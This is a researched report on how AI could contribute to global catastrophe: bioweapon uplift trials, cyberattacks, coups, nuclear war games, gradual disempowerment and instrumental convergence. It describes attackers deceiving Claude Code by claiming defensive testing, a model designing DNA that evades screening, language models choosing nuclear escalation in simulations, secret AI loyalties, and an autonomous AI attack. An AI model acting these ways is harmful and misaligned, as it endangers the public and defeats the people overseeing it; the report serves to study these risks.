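Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic reported that the internet group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. It released the model with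 stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious contribution to weapons, though it had not shown one. With groups this small, a few unusually able people could change the result noticeably.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for Amazon. The researchers asked 527 people with at most some relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some used an unreleased Amazon model, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

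The 139 people working on biology showed no material uplift, although experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as an experienced specialist teacher's in 19 per cent of cases. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model until it no longer exceeded the threshold. A radiological weapon could do terrible harm to a city, but like sarin it can't spread by itself, so it is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

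The Amazon and Anthropic results for biology may not conflict, because the companies used different models, tasks and grading methods. But neither trial required anyone to make anything.

### Novices in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

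Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12 per cent to 27 per cent.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent), and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That would be a modest benefit, and the range makes a fivefold uplift from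 mid-2025 models look unlikely, at least for beginners.

The laboratory was easier than real life because participants had a fully equipped room and an inventory of supplies, including irrelevant ones, and didn't have to connect the steps into one project. But it was also harder, because they worked four hours a day for eight weeks, with no outside help and no study at home, while real attackers would set their own timetable.

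### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, but a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, while the latest models score about twice that on their own, which suggests that people who use a model badly can get much less from it than it is capable of. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to copy than to read about.

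Small failure rates also compound over a long procedure. If a project has ten steps and a person has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one, the chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A model that raised the chance at each step to 85 per cent would raise the chance of finishing to about 20 per cent. A small benefit at each step could therefore make a large difference to the outcome, but a trial of 153 people might not detect it.

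Another explanation is that the models were wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation re-examined the Active Site transcripts and notebooks. They looked at a part of one task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their final attempt with both the right pieces and the right method. Of these, 12 succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29 and 21 per cent of the original 56.

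More knowledgeable models wouldn't help much if clumsy lab work caused most of the trial's failures, but they would if bad advice caused many of them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The 41 per cent figure calls for some caution, because the 29 people who got that far may have been more capable than the rest. Even so, the reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models people use now.

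Most of the later evidence comes from trials on paper. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes two trials in which people used the model to plan biological work. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes in a virology protocol, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, so part of these differences may be noise. In the other trial, which concerned a catastrophic attack, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

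Anthropic nevertheless treats several recent models, including Mythos 5.1, as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers help to people with basic technical training. MCNAIR points this out in a review of the company's risk assessment. The assessment now concentrates on whether the models could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic applies the lower threshold as a precaution, whether or not a laboratory trial has shown that a model gives people with basic training this help.

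The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar position on biological weapons. Developers could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, and the report treats this as a serious warning, though it also expresses doubts about the real-world effect. The Active Site and SecureBio analyses support both the warning and the doubts.

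### Materials, skill and defenders

An attacker with perfect instructions still needs equipment and ingredients. Laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars online, but an attacker may also need custom DNA, and many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. According to Homeland Security Newswire, biosecurity experts gave measured praise to new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which are intended to deter bioterrorism. AI could help attackers get around such checks. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview could design sequences that would assemble properly or evade screening, but could not reliably do both at once. So screening is still an obstacle, though we shouldn't expect every later model to have the same weakness.

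One objection, which Danzig made about Aum, is that making a weapon takes hands-on skill. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan quoted in Hindustan Times, says that producing a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that critics group very different skills under one name. They say that manual techniques take days or weeks to learn and carrying out a full procedure takes weeks or months, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences that American universities awarded in 2022.

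The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult for beginners. Yet hardly anyone in either group finished the whole sequence. The figure for degrees is also a problem for the wider argument, because if basic skills are enough and hundreds of thousands of people already have them, a lack of skill can't be the main reason that attacks are so rare, and giving more people the skill might change little. The case for fearing AI uplift depends on the missing skill being hard enough to stop most would-be attackers now, but easy enough for a model to supply.

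Their best reply may be that novices aren't the right people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before. If so, the danger may come from a disaffected scientist or a small trained team, and we can learn little about them from a trial of novices.

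Automation could also reduce the need for people to do laboratory work by hand. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and repaired some failures, and the published demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. Turner points out that the work doesn't establish that novices could do anything dangerous, but it does make it less safe to assume that AI will remain unable to do physical laboratory work.

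Defenders also gain from AI. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But a vaccine designed in a day still needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. Defenders probably gain most from AI that helps them before an attack, for instance by spotting suspicious orders or requests.

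The Irish Times reports that a University of Cambridge study from July 2026 found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices. This makes it harder to dismiss the concern that violent groups have the motive to misuse AI and are willing to ask it for help, though designing explosives is very different from causing a pandemic.

### A trial that would settle the size of the uplift

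A better trial would repeat Active Site's laboratory work with current models, without their safety filters, and with many more people than the roughly 76 it had in each group. If about 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

Researchers should also include small teams and people with biology degrees in the trial, and compare each group with similar people who have only the internet. Participants would need to find their own suppliers, and investigators would intercept the orders. Participants would also need to take a harmless stand-in through the whole process over several months. Researchers should train them to use the models well, because a determined attacker would learn to do so.

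None of this would be very expensive compared with developing a frontier model. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says staff who could run it were harder to find than the money. It recommends a new trial about every six months, since four frontier models came out during that trial. METR also wants researchers to start designing studies of experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

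The organisers should say beforehand what result would change policy. METR suggests that an uplift of, for example, 15 percentage points would be informative now that there is a baseline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently thought that much of the risk depends on things other than novices' laboratory skills. A trial that measures how much AI adds to those skills doesn't show how many people would use them to kill.

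### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks includes real cases as well as trials. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers broke the job into harmless-looking pieces and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

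The model's output also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to verify its account. If the account is right, AI can carry out most of a real attack. But the case isn't evidence that AI lets novices do what only experts could do before, because a state-sponsored group could presumably have hired hackers. By the tests in the previous section, this is closer to amplifying than to enabling, and the attackers' aim was spying rather than destruction.

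Claude Mythos Preview raised the concern that much less skilled people could soon do the same. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling access to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers previously unknown ways into essentially all of the world's software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

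The distinction matters for defenders because a model that is good at exploiting flaws makes every known but unrepaired flaw more dangerous, and hospitals and power companies often take months to install repairs. But once someone has written a repair, it can reach millions of computers within hours, which isn't true of a vaccine, so giving defenders the model first makes more sense for software than it would for biology. Defenders had little time before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

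The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Its evidence predates Mythos Preview and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which no person directed. The case that AI enables serious cyberattacks is now stronger than the case that it enables biological attacks, but it is less clear how a cyberattack would kill millions of people. An attacker would have to disable essential services in many countries and keep them disabled while people tried to restore them.

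### Seizing a state with few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a different danger in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, such refusals would matter much less.

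Davidson and colleagues identify three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then trust, including military ones. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen in an established democracy.

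The argument about coups, like the one about bioterrorism, is that AI removes an obstacle that has protected us. The people who might attempt a coup already have power, so there are far fewer of them to watch, but their motive is much more common than a wish for mass death. A coup could also lead to permanent lock-in, because rulers who don't need the population's cooperation have less to fear from strikes, mutinies or the ageing of their generals.

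There is much less evidence for this than for biology. Nobody has run a trial of a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems being considerably more capable in the relevant areas than anything a plotter has used so far. An army would also have to hand real control of its weapons to AI, which would give opponents time to object. The plotters would need to be confident that the AI systems would obey them afterwards. But soldiers and officials might not recognise the danger while handing over their work one task at a time, especially if each change saved money.

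Efforts to prevent bioterrorism can make a coup easier. Keeping the most capable models within a few companies makes it harder for a terrorist to use them, but gives those companies and their governments more of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. One way to reduce both dangers is to restrict what the public can do with a model, let independent bodies inspect it for hidden loyalties, and give courts, legislatures and rival agencies access to systems as capable as those the executive uses.

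## The view that AI mainly makes existing dangers worse

Many researchers think AI adds to catastrophic risk mainly by making existing dangers more likely or more severe. Nine states already have nuclear weapons, diseases already pass from animals to people, and the great powers already distrust each other. Unlike AI-assisted terrorism or coups, some of the worst of these dangers don't depend on anyone new wanting to do harm. If the researchers are right, AI could contribute to a global catastrophe without becoming superhuman or turning against us, and much of the remedy would lie outside AI, in areas such as arms control and public health.

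### Risk factors

This view draws on the concept of an existential risk factor, which comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A risk factor is a situation or event that may not be an existential catastrophe itself, but makes one more likely or leaves us less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might end without threatening humanity's future but could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

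Ord measures a risk factor by how much safer we would be without it:

Contribution of a factor = chance of existential catastrophe now − chance if the factor were as low as possible

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that a tenth of that risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. On these estimates, great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, many times the 0.1 per cent Ord gave for nuclear war. The two figures overlap, though, because one catastrophe could count towards both.

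Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the idea to AI a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They propose that already documented effects of AI could make existential catastrophes more likely, even if nobody ever builds human-level general intelligence. AI could do this by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by making information less trustworthy. They call this a hypothesis and trace causal pathways without estimating how much risk each adds.

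Someone can accept that AI is a risk factor and still think its main danger lies elsewhere. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI systems whose aims conflict with ours at one in ten, which is more than half of his one in six total for all causes.

### Who takes this view

The clearest official statement of this view is in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which RAND carried out under the US Act of 2022. In it, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues compare AI to "pouring gas on a fire". Unlike an asteroid or a virus, AI has no physical effect of its own, and they argue that it does harm mainly by influencing or taking over human decisions about other dangerous things.

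RAND says AI can amplify a catastrophic risk either by helping a malicious person or by influencing a critical system in ways that don't match human goals. This meaning of "amplify" includes much of what this report calls enabling or directly causing harm, so RAND's conclusion that AI mainly amplifies other risks depends partly on how it defines the word.

Willis and colleagues describe how AI could lead to catastrophe through nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the disruption of institutions and infrastructure. The environmental route seems the weakest. They imagine an AI system that maximises farm output and speeds up deforestation because nobody told it that forests have value, but they acknowledge that such activities alone are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They found little evidence about how likely or how severe an AI catastrophe would be, and not enough to suggest that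 AI would cause a global one by worsening existing dangers within the period they considered. Although one of their tables lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, they write in the accompanying text that the uncertainty is too great to tell with any confidence.

They also call planning for response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because the routes to disaster are so uncertain. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If AI causes harm by making pandemics and wars worse, vaccine factories and food reserves are part of the response to AI, and we can build them without knowing which route a disaster will take.

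Stauffer and colleagues reached a similar view in their 2023 note for the UN disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council. They surveyed experts on which of 302 recognised hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought that it could, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing from the list, and the note singles them out as the two processes most able to create, change or amplify other hazards. The survey therefore didn't measure what share of experts would have agreed about AI.

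In August 2026 Angela Kellett wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of risks that already exist. Kellett was describing an 18-month project on AI's effects on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. Its main report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), uses the formula

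Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

and argues that AI may raise all three at once. If the three really do multiply, modest changes add up quickly. An increase of 20 per cent in each would raise the risk by 73 per cent, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73. Nobody has measured the actual increases. The Federation of American Scientists also takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI systems could escape human control and become a threat themselves, so it isn't claiming that amplification is all we need to worry about.

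### Less time and too much trust in a nuclear crisis

AI could make nuclear war more likely by leaving leaders less time to think. Armies adopt AI to process information and coordinate responses faster, and their rivals do the same to avoid falling behind. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that this leaves less time for human judgement, and that commanders may act on an AI recommendation rather than wait for a detailed analysis. It considers the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk from military AI.

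Faster analysis should, in principle, give leaders more time to decide. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. If AI cut the time needed to assess a warning from ten minutes to five, the president would have five more minutes. But the gain would disappear if the other side's forces also became faster, or if officials treated a quick assessment as a reason for a quick decision.

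People might also trust AI too much. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted the new system and partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. People might be less sceptical of an AI warning system that made fewer mistakes. Willis and colleagues point to research on automation complacency, in which people who rely on a computer stop looking for information themselves. Researchers have found it in aviation, medicine and the military.

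Willis and colleagues think the least likely nuclear scenario is a launch that no human intended. They think it much more likely that AI would give false information to the person deciding whether to launch. This could happen because of a fault in the system or because an attacker had tampered with it.

A leader could also trust AI too much when planning an attack. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden missiles, and a new AI system can find each one with 99 per cent reliability. The chance of finding all 100 is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A leader who struck first because of the system's reputation would more likely than not face retaliation.

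According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises help with the least likely scenario, in which AI makes that decision itself, but they don't stop AI from shaping the assessments and options that reach a president.

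### Language models in war games

Some researchers have tried to find out what advice AI might give by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential early experiment in 2024. In each game, one of five models controlled eight invented countries for up to 14 turns. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated. Some began arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

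Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate version with newer models, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced one side's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side knew it was accidental.

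| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

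After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models sometimes became less violent, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

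Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend an action from a short list. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

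The models were also inconsistent. All five attempts gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts but not on others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

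In the most artificial of these experiments, language affected how often a model launched a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make the last move of a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the figure from 40 to 93 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

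GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so we can see how much its behaviour depended on the set-up:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from a list of five | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Launching guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs |

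These figures aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game and only one when answering a single question. Even so, a claim about how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons means little unless it specifies the circumstances.

### What simulated leaders can show

The experiments are useful evidence about AI advisers. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat one day and diplomacy the next, given the same facts, is too unreliable to use in a crisis. Consistency alone isn't enough, since in the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions but also recommended nuclear use most often.

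They are much weaker evidence about human leaders. A language model has no family or city to lose, and it may treat the crisis as a game it should win. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and Payne gave one side a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable, which probably explains some of the unpredictable behaviour. Real leaders do make concessions, as in 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba and John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

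None of the three 2026 experiments included people playing the same games. Jensen and colleagues say they have no human answers to compare with the models', so we can't tell whether threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent of answers is more or less aggressive than experts would recommend. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with national security experts, in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

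The experiments also leave out the most important situation, in which a person makes the decision after getting advice from an AI. An official might ignore a reckless recommendation or accept it because there is no time to check it.

### Competition

Competition can lead sensible people to accept risks that they would refuse if they had no rivals. Suppose two AI developers can each spend six months on safety tests or skip them. Skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would hurt both. A developer that gets ahead gains 1 unit, one that falls behind loses 1, and the disaster would cost each of them 50. The expected result for one developer is:

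| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 0 | −1.5 |
| Developer skips the tests | +0.5 | −1 |

The developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. But if both skip them, each ends up with −1 instead of the 0 they could have had. This can happen even if neither is greedy or careless, and more competitors would make it worse, because each considers only the risk it adds.

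Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the mere belief in an AI arms race could discourage states from cooperating, weaken safety precautions and increase pressure to build autonomous weapons. An "AI cold war" could also make armed conflict more likely and divert money and attention from other existential risks. Willis and colleagues add that using AI for military deception could erode trust between rivals, which would make arms control harder.

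There is some evidence that competition is already having this effect. As described earlier, four leading developers have weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines. They may have been responding to rivals, but they may also have decided that the promises were impractical. Rivals can still agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear arsenals while they were enemies. In the example above, a law requiring both developers to test would leave each of them better off.

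Competition only partly fits the view that AI merely worsens older dangers. A race between armies makes war, an old danger, more likely, but a race between developers mostly makes it more likely that somebody will release a misaligned system, which is a danger that didn't exist before AI.

### Shared facts and working institutions

People need to agree on some basic facts to deal with a disaster together. For example, suppose that each person with a new disease would infect three others if nobody were immune, and that a vaccine gives complete protection. If 70 per cent of people take it, each case leads to 0.9 new cases on average (3 × 0.3), and the outbreak dies out. If false stories reduce trust in the vaccine and only 60 per cent take it, each case leads to 1.2 new cases (3 × 0.4), and the outbreak can grow into an epidemic.

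AI makes such stories easier to produce and harder to recognise. In Argentina's 2023 presidential election, one campaign made a fake video in which the opposing candidate appeared to explain how a market for human organs would work. Willis and colleagues worry that material like this could undermine elections, journalism and trust in the authorities. They acknowledge that political activists have spread misinformation for generations, but say that doing so has never been so easy, or the results so convincing. People rejected vaccines long before AI, though, perhaps more because of whom they trusted than because of how many false stories they saw. If so, making false stories easier to produce might change less than we would expect.

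Fake messages could do physical damage too. Willis and colleagues describe an attack in which criminals send electricity customers fake discount offers, so that millions of people use more power at the busiest time of day and the grid fails. The attackers would not need to break into the power company's computers.

Institutions can also lose some of their power over the companies they are supposed to regulate. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a proposed law that would make platforms pay for news. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use this case to show how hard it can be for a government to deal with a very large technology company. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the case is also an example of an institution that worked.

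Willis and colleagues argue that whether disruptions like these become a global catastrophe will depend more on how fragile and closely connected our systems are than on any revolutionary ability of AI. This seems right for the vaccine example, where the disease causes the deaths.

### Losing influence without an attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system attacking them. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. Employers need workers, businesses need customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can withhold their cooperation, which gives them some power even where they can't vote.

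AI could weaken that power through a series of decisions that are each sensible. A company replaces its staff because AI does the work better and more cheaply. As more companies do this, wages make up less of the economy, and ordinary people's spending has less influence on what gets produced. The government collects more of its taxes from companies run largely by AI and less from workers, so it has less reason to keep workers healthy, educated and content. Something similar may already happen in some countries that rely on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on their citizens' taxes. AI also produces more of the news, art and companionship that shape people's opinions.

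These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that had grown rich through AI could lobby for rules that suited them, and citizens who had lost their economic power would find it harder to resist. The surveillance that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss would make protest harder still. A country that kept people in charge could fall behind the others, so competition would push even reluctant governments to hand over control too. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think that people's loss of influence could become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

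Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of RAND's 2024 assessment, raised a similar concern at a RAND event, suggesting that AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" that wears away the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives. The assessment found no compelling evidence that human disempowerment could occur in the next 30 years. But that finding concerned a takeover by extremely capable AI, so it is little evidence about a gradual loss of influence.

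One objection is that people could use the power they still have to protect themselves. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, or give every citizen a stake in them, and AI assistants that acted in their users' interests could help people organise. A citizen with a secure income from AI companies might have more freedom than a worker does now. The reply is that these arrangements would last only as long as rulers respected them, and rulers would have less reason to do so once they no longer needed the public. It therefore matters a great deal whether people secure these protections while governments still depend on the public.

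There is little direct evidence either way. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we should expect governments to become less responsive to the public as wages' share of national income falls, even in countries that still hold free elections. Researchers could look for that pattern well before any loss of control became permanent.

### How AI could reduce other risks

AI might also make us safer. Willis and colleagues say AI could help people detect and limit pandemics, asteroid impacts and climate change, and act as a check on human error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists better data analysis and forecasting among AI's potential benefits, alongside the existing risks that AI worsens.

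Early detection could be valuable in an outbreak. If the number of cases doubles every five days, detecting the disease 15 days sooner would let health officials respond when the outbreak is one-eighth the size, provided they believe the warning and act on it. In a nuclear crisis, AI could check a warning against data from other sensors and alert a president if they don't match. If AI cut the threat, vulnerability and consequence in the Federation's formula by 20 per cent each, it would reduce the risk by almost half.

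Some of these benefits matter much more than others. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole world strikes about once every 10 million years, a chance of 0.001 per cent per century. If AI eliminated that danger, an increase in the chance of nuclear war from, say, 10 to 10.001 per cent would cancel the gain. The estimates they collected of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. AI's net effect on older dangers therefore depends mostly on how it affects war and pandemics, and we know very little about either effect.

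The case that AI worsens particular dangers is stronger than the case that it increases the total danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they don't try to assess the net effect, and a reader could accept every mechanism they describe and still think that AI will make the world safer overall.

Researchers could measure some of these effects. They could run crisis exercises for experienced officers and officials, with both simulated attacks and false alarms, and give AI advice to a randomly chosen half of the participants. They could then compare how often each group retaliated against false alarms, how often it missed attacks, and how long it took to decide. For pandemics, researchers could compare how quickly health agencies detected outbreaks before and after adopting AI, using agencies that adopted it later as a control group.

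We would have to rely on judgement for the total. Forecasters could estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe in a world where AI keeps improving and in one where progress stops at today's level. The difference would be close to Ord's measure of a risk factor, except that it could be negative. Nobody could check the long-term estimates for decades, but forecasters could also predict the results of the exercises and the outbreak comparisons, which would give us some idea of whose judgement to trust.

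## The view that AI systems could cause the catastrophe themselves

Some researchers worry more about a catastrophe that nobody chooses than about a deliberate one, such as a terrorist designing a virus or a president ordering a nuclear strike. They think developers may build AI systems that are better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, and that these systems may have aims nobody intended. They also think almost any such aim would give a system a reason to take control away from us. For most of its history, this argument was about hypothetical systems, but there is now some evidence about real ones, including an attack in July 2026 that no person directed.

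### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Nick Bostrom set out the central idea, instrumental convergence, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argues that AI systems with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, such as surviving, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. For example, a machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making paperclips would both do better with more computers, and being switched off would stop either from making further progress.

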